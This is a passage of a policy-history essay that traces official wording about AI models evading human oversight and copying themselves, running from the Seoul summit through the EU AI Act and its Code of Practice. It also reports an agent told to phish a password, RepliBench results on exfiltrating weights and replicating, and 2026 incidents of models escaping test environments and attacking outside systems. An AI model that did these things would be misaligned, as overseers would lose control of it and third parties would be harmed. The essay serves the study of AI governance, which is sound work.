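Ministers hedged much less about what to do. They acknowledged the "necessity" of preventing misuse and misalignment while leaving open how much harm would follow, which is reasonable when the size of a risk is unknown. Their suggested safeguard, "the capacity for meaningful human oversight", is less convincing because it might fail for exactly those models that can evade oversight.

### Earlier texts on evading control

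The closest early match for the first half of paragraph 1.4 is a May 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues. They wrote of "a misaligned AI system evading human oversight" and of the "misuse or misalignment of general-purpose models", and they paired capability with propensity throughout. All three ideas reappear in paragraph 1.4 in almost the same words. The drafters in Seoul may not have taken them from the paper, because by 2024 these terms were common among people who worked on AI safety. The UK government had already written of "loss of human control and oversight" in its notes from the Bletchley roundtables.

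Anderljung and colleagues published their paper two months later, in July 2023. Seven people were authors of both papers. The second paper proposed regulating frontier AI and listed four capabilities that might be dangerous enough to justify regulation. Three of them have close counterparts in Executive Order 14110, in the same sequence.

| Subject | Anderljung and colleagues | Executive Order 14110 |
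|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "Allowing a non-expert to design and synthesize new biological or chemical weapons" | "lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" such weapons |
| Hacking | "unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities" | "powerful offensive cyber operations" |
| Evasion | "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" | "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" |

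The item missing from the order is personalised disinformation. The evasion clause is the most telling match because "through means of" is slightly odd English. Most people would write "by means of" or just "through". Two drafters writing independently about models evading control might both mention deception, but they would be unlikely to also choose "obfuscation" and introduce both words with the same unusual phrase.

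The usual explanation would be that officials took the clause from the paper, directly or through somebody's notes. But the wording in the table comes from a revised version of the paper, issued on 7 November 2023, a week after the order. If the clause was added in that revision, it may have been taken from the order instead. This seems unlikely because the list is central to the paper's definition of frontier AI, but the dates alone do not show which text had the clause first.

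### The executive order

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order as published in the Federal Register, includes the evasion clause in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". To qualify, a model must be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and be useful in many contexts. It must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it performs very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Helping to evade human control is one of the order's three examples of such tasks.

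This definition is based on capability alone. A model could meet it without any tendency to evade oversight. The definition also applies whether or not the developer has added technical safeguards, so it could cover a model even if users could not access the dangerous capability.

It is also unclear whether the model or its user is evading oversight. The natural reading is that the model escapes its overseers, especially for readers who know the paper by Anderljung and colleagues. But a model that "permits" evasion might instead be helping a dishonest trader hide losses from a bank's compliance staff. The other two examples fit this second reading because they are about people using a model for harm, as does the mention of "users" in the sentence on safeguards. Ministers at Seoul removed the ambiguity by referring to a model's own capability or propensity to evade oversight.

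Unlike the summit texts, the order had legal force within the American government. In it, President Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to set up guidelines for testing AI, especially dual-use foundation models. The order's definition of that term determined which models the guidelines mainly covered.

### Earlier texts on self-replication

The American company commitments were an early official text on models copying themselves. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) dates them to 21 July 2023 and names the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to have their models tested for several dangers, and to pay significant attention to "the capacity for models to make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'". The promises covered only models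 more powerful than those already available, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2.

The G7 code of conduct, dated 30 October in the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023), has nearly the same clause, which refers to "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". The last four words extend the clause to a model that trains a new model without copying itself.

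The G7 code of conduct almost certainly borrows from the company commitments, although it does not cite them. When the White House published the commitments, it also announced that it would work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". The code that followed repeats long passages exactly, including 20 consecutive words about guarding against insider threats. Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* also describes the code as building on existing policies of G7 members.

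The link from the G7 code to the Seoul statement is much weaker. All seven G7 countries and the EU adopted the statement, so their officials presumably knew the code. But ministers used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation", which has a different origin, instead of the code's "self-replicate" or "training other models".

### Who coined "autonomous replication and adaptation"?

The term came from ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center that later became the independent testing organisation METR. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues used it for a cluster of three abilities: acquiring resources, copying oneself and adapting to new challenges "in the wild". A model can meet this definition without breaking out of its developer's computers. Shevlane and colleagues included breaking out in a similar category,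 which they called "self-proliferation".

The team built four agents from Claude and GPT-4 and gave them 12 tasks, from looking up a piece of text to training a language model further. The agents could finish only the easiest tasks. In one of the harder ones, the researchers told a GPT-4 agent to obtain a particular person's Harvard password with a fake email. The target was a student volunteer, and the researchers did not let the agent send anything to outsiders. The agent drafted emails and partly built a fake login page, but made several crucial errors.

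These tests measured capability rather than propensity. The agent tried to steal a password because the researchers had told it to, so the result is no evidence about what it would have done without that instruction.

How well the tests measured capability was also debatable. In a discussion under the team's announcement, *ARC Evals new report*, a commenter described getting ChatGPT to count the dogs in an image, a task GPT-4 had failed, after giving it only the error messages from its own program. The commenter thought the right question was "can any agent ever do the thing", not whether one particular agent could. The team replied that the report was meant to demonstrate a method, and that solving parts of a task is very different from completing it without help. Both points are fair, though the commenter's question is somewhat closer to the ministers' wording, which refers to a "potential"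 capability. The ministers did not explain how hard testers should try before concluding that a model lacks it.

The term spread quickly. By October 2023 a survey of the field, *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), credited ARC Evals with the term. British officials used it in their discussion paper on 25 October. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the ARC Evals report, was one of the outside experts who reviewed that paper for the UK government. On 26 October OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* listed it as one of four categories of catastrophic risk, and OpenAI used it again in an update written for the Bletchley summit.

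The term "autonomous replication and adaptation" most likely reached the ministers through Britain's discussion paper, since Britain co-chaired the Seoul summit. But the term was so common by then that any delegation could have suggested it. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI has since placed autonomous replication and adaptation among areas that could pose severe risks but did not yet meet its criteria for full tracking.

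### The Beijing statement

The phrase about human approval most closely matches one in a statement by scientists. On 10 and 11 March 2024, Chinese and Western experts met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings about extreme risks from AI. They agreed on five "red lines" for AI systems. The first, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), rules out systems that can copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance".

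Ten weeks later, ministers used the first four of those words in the same order and about the same subject. The words are ordinary, but "explicit human approval" is a fairly unusual condition to attach to software copying itself, and none of the 2023 clauses on self-replication includes it.

The scientists, however, required approval *and* assistance, while the ministers required approval *or* permission. Under the Beijing wording, a model that can copy itself without help crosses the line even if it would always ask first. Under the Seoul wording, the model's capability is still a concern, but copying itself with permission would not count as evasion. The scientists also included self-improvement and the creation of new AI systems at least as capable as the original, both of which the ministers left out.

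Another of the scientists' red lines barred AI systems from misleading their designers or regulators about their "likelihood or capability" of crossing the other lines. That phrase is nearly the same as "capability or propensity", although Shevlane and colleagues also used "propensity".

The Beijing wording could have reached Seoul in several ways. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that the 24 signatories included British government officials, and Britain helped to run the Seoul summit. Yoshua Bengio, who had co-written the paper with Shevlane and reviewed the British discussion paper, also signed. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the scientists also presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic. At the Seoul summit, the head of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, called for international red lines,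 but that speech probably came too late to affect the text, and China did not sign the statement.

All this makes it plausible that the Seoul statement borrowed from the scientists, but that is still an inference. I know of no draft, interview or footnote in which anyone involved in the statement credits them.

### A dated line of descent

| Date | Text | What it contributed | Evidence for the link |
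|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Shevlane and colleagues | Evading human oversight; capability and propensity | Documented link to the next paper through seven shared authors; link to Seoul inferred |
| July 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues | Evading human control by deception | Link to the executive order inferred from very similar wording |
| 21 July 2023 | White House company commitments | Models that "self-replicate" | Link to the G7 code documented by a stated plan and long identical passages |
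| By October 2023 | Kinniment and colleagues | "Autonomous replication and adaptation" | Origin of the term documented; its route to Seoul inferred |
| 30 October 2023 | G7 code of conduct | Self-replication and training other models | Link to Seoul inferred, and weak |
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Evasion of "human control or oversight" | Link to Seoul inferred, and weak |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | "Issues of control", with no named conduct | Seoul ministers acknowledged the Bletchley summit, but did not reuse this phrase |
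| March 2024 | IDAIS statement | Copying "without explicit human approval" | Link to Seoul inferred from wording and possible contacts |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | All of these ideas in one sentence | Ministers named no source for paragraph 1.4 |

Any link between earlier documents and the wording of the Seoul statement is an inference. Ministers mentioned one scientific document, the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, but as a shared source of evidence, not as the source of their wording.

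President Biden signed the executive order on 30 October 2023, two days before governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration, although the Federal Register did not print it until 1 November. The order therefore cannot have taken its evasion clause from the published Declaration, which has no such clause. It is also almost seven months older than the Seoul statement. An American legislator looking for words about AI systems that evade human control could have found them in a US government document before either summit text existed.

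President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A White House order later that month required officials to review every policy and regulation that agencies had adopted under the revoked one. The definition of a dual-use foundation model lost its legal force, but it had been public for more than a year, and anyone drafting a bill could still copy it.

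## How did the Bletchley phrase enter the EU AI Act?

European lawmakers copied the phrase word for word into Recital 110, one of the introductory paragraphs of the AI Act, and credited it to unnamed "international approaches". This is the clearest case of such reuse from either summit text. The recital imposes no duty by itself, but the EU's Code of Practice later cited it when making loss of control one of four risks that signatories must always assess.

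The EU AI Act is neither a national nor a state law, so it fits awkwardly into a comparison of the two. It applies more widely than most of those laws because an EU regulation takes effect directly in all 27 member states, without national parliaments having to pass it. The UK Government's list of those represented at Bletchley names the EU and only six of its member states.

### Fourteen words in a row

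At Bletchley, governments warned of "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Lawmakers repeated that phrase word for word in the Act, where they wrote that international approaches had "so far identified the need to pay attention to risks from" these problems. Holistic AI's *Recital 110* reproduces the text.

| Wording in the AI Act | Where | Earlier wording |
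|---|---|---|
| "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Recital 110 | Bletchley Declaration: identical |
| "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" | Recital 110 | G7 code of conduct: identical |
| "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models | Article 3(64) | Bletchley Declaration: "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" |

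The first phrase would not have been written twice by chance. It is harder to rule out that both documents took it from an earlier text, but no earlier text with the full phrase is known, and the passages Bloomberg published from the October 2023 draft of the Declaration have "issues of control" without the words about human intent. EU officials probably did not write the phrase for the Act first and then bring it to Bletchley, since lawmakers credited it to international approaches, which comes close to citing the summit without naming it.

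The plural "approaches" is justified because the Act's sentence joins at least two international texts. The clause on models copying themselves, which comes later in the sentence, has no equivalent in what governments agreed at Bletchley. It matches the G7 code rather than the White House company commitments, which lack the words "training other models".

The third match is weaker, because comparing a model with the best existing ones is an obvious way to define the most advanced models in a changing field, and two drafters could easily do it in similar words. However, it is the only one of the three in a binding article, where it defines the "high-impact capabilities" that make a model subject to the strictest rules.

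The dates are consistent with the phrase coming from Bletchley. The EU took part at Bletchley at the start of November 2023, while its negotiators were still arguing about how to regulate general-purpose models. They reached a political agreement on the Act about five weeks later, in December. Commission officials were involved in both negotiations, which is the simplest explanation of how the phrase reached the Act. The European Parliament approved the text in March 2024, two months before ministers met in Seoul, so the recital's wording did not come from the published Seoul statement.

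### What a recital can do

Lawmakers use recitals to explain why they adopted a law and how they want people to read it. The EU's Court of Justice has long held that a recital has no binding force of its own and cannot override an article, so nobody can fine a company for breaching Recital 110.

The duties are in the articles. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, test their models, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk by three conditions:

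- The risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of harm to things like public health, safety or fundamental rights.
- It can spread at scale along the value chain, meaning from the developer to the businesses that build on the model and on to their customers.

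Neither article lists particular risks, so a lawyer asking whether a model escaping its developer's control could be a systemic risk has to look in the recital for an example.

The definition also narrows the meaning of "issues of control". The phrase was arguably broad enough in the Bletchley Declaration to cover a badly designed hiring tool, but it can hardly cover one in the Act. The definition is limited to risks specific to the most advanced models, and an old, simple program could pose the same risk as the hiring tool.

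It would be strange to read the international list as having no bearing on the term "systemic risks", because lawmakers introduced it with "In particular" in a paragraph about what those risks are. A sceptical company could still argue that they merely reported a foreign concern without adopting it. When lawmakers describe systemic risks in their own words, at the start of the recital, they mention major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes, but not loss of control. The closest they come is naming "the level of autonomy of the model" as something that influences risk.

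### From the recital to the Code of Practice

Articles this general are hard to follow, so lawmakers provided for codes of practice with the details. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the voluntary code for general-purpose models, published on 10 July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers whose models the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

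In that chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four "specified systemic risks": weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control as the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes it lists include misalignment with human intent or values, self-replication, deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and power-seeking.

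The Code's definition is much better than anything in the summit texts. Governments at Bletchley wrote of issues of control "relating to" alignment without saying how the two are related. In the Code, misalignment is one of the possible causes of losing control. The trading program that nobody can stop in time easily fits the Code's definition, whereas it was a doubtful case under the Bletchley wording, but such a program would rarely be a general-purpose model.

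The experts' list of risky propensities also separates two ideas that "human intent" had combined. It has different entries for "misalignment with human intent" and "misalignment with human values", and its example of the second is disregard for fundamental rights. An AI agent that rejects every job applicant over fifty with its employer's approval matches somebody's intent, but it would still be misaligned with human values.

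Another list, of risky capabilities, includes "capabilities to evade human oversight", which is nearly the Seoul wording. This similarity is not enough to credit Seoul, because a May 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues used the same vocabulary a year before the ministers did. Its co-authors included Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the Code's working groups, and Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair.

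### What a signatory must do about loss of control

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies that have signed the chapter must always assess all four specified risks. A signatory about to release a new model therefore cannot leave out loss of control, even if it thinks the model is far too limited to escape anyone's control.

The company first writes scenarios, one of which might describe a coding agent copying itself to a rented server during a routine job. The company then tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art, and takes steps to keep the model from deliberately underperforming. Samwald and colleagues suggest that testers need at least 20 working days for most risks. Outside evaluators normally have to test the model too, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and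 found none.

Next, the company compares the results with risk tiers that it set in advance. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model can do. One tier might be "can copy itself to another computer in half of all attempts when told to". For less prominent systemic risks, a company can use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable, but for loss of control it must use tiers.

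The experts require companies to define the tiers by capability and let them add propensity as a criterion. A model that could escape therefore reaches a high tier even if it shows no inclination to do so. Good coding agents have many of the relevant skills, so this requirement is stricter than it may sound.

The company may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable, with a safety margin. Otherwise it has to take measures such as holding the model back, restricting it or adding safeguards, and then repeat the assessment. The commitment applies to development and internal use as well as release. By the time the model is on the market, the company must have reported the reasons for its decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules.

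If a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make it work) out of secure storage and this amounts to a serious security breach, the company must report it within five days of learning of the model's involvement. The deadline is two days if the model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

### Is the recital just decoration?

There is a decent case that the Code would have included loss of control even without Recital 110. The recital binds nobody and does not contain the phrase "loss of control". Several of the people who wrote the Code had studied the risk for years and would presumably have wanted to include it. A mention in the recital was also clearly not enough to give a risk its own category, because bias and discrimination are in the same sentence as the Bletchley phrase, yet the Code includes them only among the further risks that a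 company should consider.

But the experts' job was only to spell out duties that already existed in the Act, so companies that disliked a category could complain that it had no basis there. Loss of control was easy to challenge in this way, since the Act covers "reasonably foreseeable" effects and British officials had called catastrophic loss of control "hypothetical and hotly disputed" only two years earlier. The experts could answer with the recital, which they cited as part of the legal basis for identifying risks. They explained that they had chosen the four specified risks "taking into account international approaches" under Article 56(1) and Recital 110. They also used the words "misalignment with human intent", which echo the Bletchley phrase.

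The Commission reads the Act the same way. In a press release quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, it gave "loss of control over the model" as an example of the systemic risks that the Act requires providers to assess and mitigate. By August 2025, at least one developer had organised its safety framework around the four categories.

So the recital was useful, mainly because it permitted the category. It is less clear that the Bletchley phrase was essential. The G7's clause on self-replication is in the same sentence and would have supported much the same category, and the definition of systemic risk is broad enough that determined experts could perhaps have justified the category without either phrase.

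A better complaint is that loss of control is still too vague a category. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* notes that the term now appears in the Code and several other texts, although policymakers lack a shared understanding of what it "concretely denotes". The Code's definition helps, but it depends heavily on the word "reliably". If an agent ignores a stop command for ten minutes and then obeys, it is unclear whether people have lost the ability to shut it down reliably. Each company answers this through the tiers it writes for itself, so two companies with equally dangerous models could reach opposite decisions and both be following the Code.

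### Who signed

About 26 companies signed the AI Code at the start, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), while Meta refused. The European Commission's later list has 21, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the loss-of-control category. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are not on the list, although China signed the Declaration that the phrase came from.

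Many signatories will never have to use the safety chapter. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk when its developer uses more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The chapter's chairs said they had drafted it with only about 5 to 15 providers in mind, in a statement included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. Meta, for example, has to assess systemic risks in any model that qualifies and show in some other way that it has done so. Signing mostly makes enforcement more predictable, because the European Commission promised to focus on whether signatories keep to the Code. It does not fully protect them, because adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

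### Enforcement in late 2026

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the original Act did not let the Commission enforce them until a year later, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

A later amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed other parts. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 when the AI is built into a regulated product. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still took effect on time. The Act's main requirements for human oversight are among the postponed rules, while the duty to assess loss of control is in force. Critics of the Bletchley summit feared that governments would put frontier risks ahead of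 present harms, and the EU has now done something like that, at least in timing.

The Commission can demand information, test models and have them withdrawn. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

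The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It already had a test case from July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said one of its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post, as 高 reported.

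In September a Commission spokesperson said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models "under control", and mentioned recalls as a last resort, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, announced that the AI Office had sent the two companies requests for information. The Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. By late November the Office had asked for more information, including the number of incidents and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

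People interviewed by Bloomberg said formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027 (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and nobody has been fined yet.

The main legal obstacle is that the Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Legal experts therefore doubt that the Act applies, although Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk. The Commission has some support in Recital 110, under which systemic risks "can arise along the entire lifecycle of the model". The companies can reply that a recital cannot cancel an exemption in an article, and the case law supports them on that point.

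AI companies may find the Code harder to get around. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it, and signatories accept that they should assess and reduce systemic risks during development, before a model is on the market. But the Code is voluntary, and the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act.

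## What did governments do with the Seoul wording afterwards?

Governments did very little with the Seoul wording for two and a half years. Ministers at Seoul planned to work out when the risks of AI become severe, but governments have not published an agreed threshold since. They did not mention models that evade human oversight in their statements at the next two summits, in Paris and New Delhi. Work on the subject continued mainly among scientists, through an international report on AI safety and tests by government institutes. In November 2026 the leaders of Britain and China both called for AI to stay under human control, though neither used the Seoul wording.

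### The missing thresholds

In paragraph W3 of the AI Seoul Summit statement, ministers set out to identify the thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be "severe absent appropriate mitigations" and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France, which opened less than nine months later.

A threshold defines a risk in terms that can be tested. Ministers might have agreed, for example, that the risk is severe once a model succeeds in half of its attempts to copy itself to an outside computer. Because they wanted to measure risk before accounting for any safeguards, a model above the threshold would not necessarily be banned, but its developer would have to show that the safeguards were good enough.

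In the UK Government press release, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said that companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". Companies have done more of their part than countries have. Several have published thresholds, although a company can also change the thresholds it sets for itself.

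Governments did some preparatory work. In the summer of 2024 the OECD asked the public how to set such thresholds. That November, public testing institutes from nine countries and the EU launched an international network in San Francisco, fulfilling an aim of the leaders' Seoul Statement of Intent. The members agreed on general principles for assessing risk, such as transparency and reproducibility, but not on a threshold.

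The EU's AI Act does set a numerical threshold, 10^25 training calculations. But the threshold measures the computation used to train a model rather than the model's capabilities, and European lawmakers had approved it before ministers met in Seoul. The risk tiers in the EU's Code of Practice are closer to what ministers had in mind, but each company defines its own tiers.

No government has explained why the thresholds never appeared. One difficulty is that a model's risk depends on more than its test scores. Paragraph 1.2 of the Seoul statement lists other things to consider, including the model's safeguards, its foreseeable misuses, its reach and the larger system around it. A coding agent confined to one laptop would get the same score on a replication test as the same agent with access to a bank's servers, but it would be less dangerous. Politics probably mattered more. President Trump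 took office three weeks before the Paris summit, so the American officials who had negotiated at Seoul were no longer in charge.

### Paris, February 2025

The French hosts of the AI Action Summit (2025) gave it a much wider agenda, including jobs, energy and open models. In the summit's statement, governments did not mention thresholds, human oversight, loss of control or models that copy themselves. They wrote that AI should be "human-centric", but that is different from being under human control, since a medical system could serve its patients very well even if no one could stop it.

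Only one short passage covers the earlier summits. In it, governments "commend the role" of Bletchley and Seoul but only "note the voluntary commitments launched there". In diplomatic writing, noting something means acknowledging that it exists without endorsing it. The only risks they promised to keep addressing were "the risks of AI to information integrity", such as convincing fake news.

The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris text, as Hamrakura's *AI Action Summit Calls for Human-Centric Approach* (2025) reported. The text's weakness on safety is unlikely to have caused their refusal or resulted from it. Of the 27 countries that adopted the Seoul statement, 21 also signed in Paris, so most of the governments that had warned of models evading human oversight accepted a text without that warning.

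The two governments also gave different reasons. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. Britain wanted more in the text about some dangers, but it did not publicly ask for the passage on evasion to be restored. Days later, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

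### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the fourth summit in the series, the first in the Global South according to *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). The United States, Britain and China all endorsed the declaration.

The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) does not contain the words "safety", "risk", "control" or "oversight". The passage closest to these topics is a paragraph on "Secure and Trusted AI", in which governments recognized the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". The declaration is about three pages long and uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

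Governments did use the word "replication" afterwards, but with another meaning. They encouraged the "replication, and scale-up of successful AI use cases", so a crop advice service that works in Kenya, for example, might also be tried in Nepal. They also praised the "replicability, and adaptability of AI systems across sectors". A program searching for reuse of Seoul's "autonomous replication and adaptation" could easily flag this last sentence, and a person would have to notice that it describes something governments want.

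| | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries listed, besides the EU | 27 | 58 | 87 |
| How many of the Seoul countries | All | 21 | 25 |
| United States and Britain | Both | Neither | Both |
| China | No | Yes | Yes |
| Human oversight | "meaningful human oversight" | Absent | Absent |
| Risks | "severe risks" from weapons and from evading oversight | Risks "to information integrity" | The word does not appear |
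| Thresholds | Planned | Absent | Absent |

The New Delhi list grew after the summit. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) counts more than 90 countries and organisations, while the official text used here lists 89.

Unlike at Bletchley, nobody seems to have softened a warning about control in the last days of the negotiation. A revised draft of 10 February, which EU officials circulated as the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), already has the same paragraph on security as the final text, word for word. If negotiators argued about control, they must have finished before then.

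### Did safety wording slow AI down?

The main public argument for the change was that talk of safety had led to rules, and that rules would hold back adoption. Vance made a version of this argument in Paris. In New Delhi, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI and argued that bureaucracy and central control would hinder adoption.

The Seoul statement imposed no duty on anyone, so it is hard to see how it could have delayed a product, and this complaint against it is weak. The complaint has more force when it is about what such texts can lead to. The Bletchley phrase, for example, helped to justify the duty to assess loss of control in the EU's Code of Practice. A government that dislikes this kind of duty has good reason to object to the wording before it is used to justify one.

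Another, less ideological reason was that most of the 87 countries at New Delhi have no company that builds frontier models. For a health ministry that cannot afford enough computing power to run a model, a model escaping its developer is a problem for others to deal with. The 87 also include Iran, Russia, Cuba and the United States, and a text that all four can endorse will not contain much about who should control what.

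Others thought the change was a mistake. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity. He wanted governments to give more attention to the risks, even though his company would have to follow any rules that resulted.

### The International AI Safety Report

The political texts moved away from the subject, but a scientific report that governments had commissioned continued to cover it. At Bletchley, governments backed a review of the evidence on frontier AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Around 30 countries, the EU and the UN nominated people to an advisory panel, but the scientists had the final say on the content. Their job was to summarise what researchers know and disagree about, not to recommend policies.

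In the UK Government's text of the Seoul Statement of Intent, leaders said they meant to use assessments such as the report "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". A California committee later used the report, which is one of the few documented ways the summits' work reached legislators.

The report has had three main editions so far. The interim report appeared on 17 May 2024, five days before ministers adopted the Seoul statement. It described loss of control as a possible future in which society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents, even once it is clear they are causing harm. It also reported broad agreement that the models of the time posed no significant risk of this kind, because they were not capable enough.

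The first full edition, from January 2025, defines loss of control more tightly, as when one or more AI systems are operating "outside of anyone's control" and people have no clear way to get it back. This sets a high bar because both conditions must be met.

The word "anyone's" excludes cases where a thief steals a model and orders it to spread across the internet. The thief still controls the model, so this is misuse and not loss of control. The Seoul wording about approval has the same effect, though probably by accident.

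The scientists' definition also requires that nobody has a clear way to regain control. The agent that ignores a stop command for ten minutes is a doubtful case under the EU's Code of Practice, but it clearly would not count under this definition. The difference makes sense, because the Code is meant to make companies act early, whereas the scientists were describing a catastrophe.

In the same edition, the scientists distinguished passive from active loss of control, much as British officials had done before Bletchley. The Seoul passage covers only the active kind. The scientists also listed "control-undermining capabilities", including deception, persuasion and autonomous replication and adaptation. They explained that active loss of control requires a system to have such a capability and use it, either because somebody told it to or because it is misaligned. Ministers had made the same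 distinction with "capability or propensity", but the scientists, more sensibly, required both parts.

According to the January 2025 edition, some experts thought active loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

The second full edition came out in February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit. The scientists wrote that an AI system would need several abilities before people could lose control of it, including the ability to evade oversight, carry out long plans and block countermeasures. They judged that current systems still lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant ones, such as working on their own for long periods. They also warned that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which makes reassuring test results less reliable.

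That edition is now ten months old and predates the incidents of July 2026, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments. The companies stopped the models, so the incidents do not meet the definition of loss of control, but they make it harder to treat evasion as purely a future problem.

### How well can models copy themselves?

Britain's AI Security Institute has published the most detailed government measurements of AI models' ability to replicate themselves. In *RepliBench* (2025), Black, Stickland and colleagues at the institute divided replication into four parts: getting money and computing power, copying the model's weights from where they are stored, setting up the copy on another computer, and keeping it running there. They wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups and gave them to five leading models in controlled environments.

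Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models, had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task groups, and in nine groups on the hardest versions of the tasks. Models could rent computers and copy weights that had only simple protection, but they had trouble passing identity checks and keeping a copy running for long.

How worrying this is depends partly on the ten attempts. A model that fails nine times before it succeeds would probably set off an alarm in any competent company, but it needs to succeed only once for a copy to get away. The tasks were also separate pieces of the work, and a model that can do each piece may still fail to put them together, because one failure anywhere ends the attempt. If a model had an 80% chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only about 41% of the time.

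The rise in models' ability to replicate themselves is clearer than their current ability. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported success rates on its replication tests of about 5% for models from 2023 and about 60% for two of the best models in the summer of 2025. It still thought a real attempt would be unlikely to succeed. Leading models have improved greatly since, so both figures are probably too low for the models of late 2026.

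Like the ARC Evals tests of 2023, these measure capability rather than propensity. Models have sometimes got around the limits people set for them, both in tests and in real incidents such as the one described in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

The institute's results are close to what governments would have needed for the thresholds they planned at Seoul. Models are scored on an existing test, but there is no agreement about which score is too high.

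### The Trump–Xi talks

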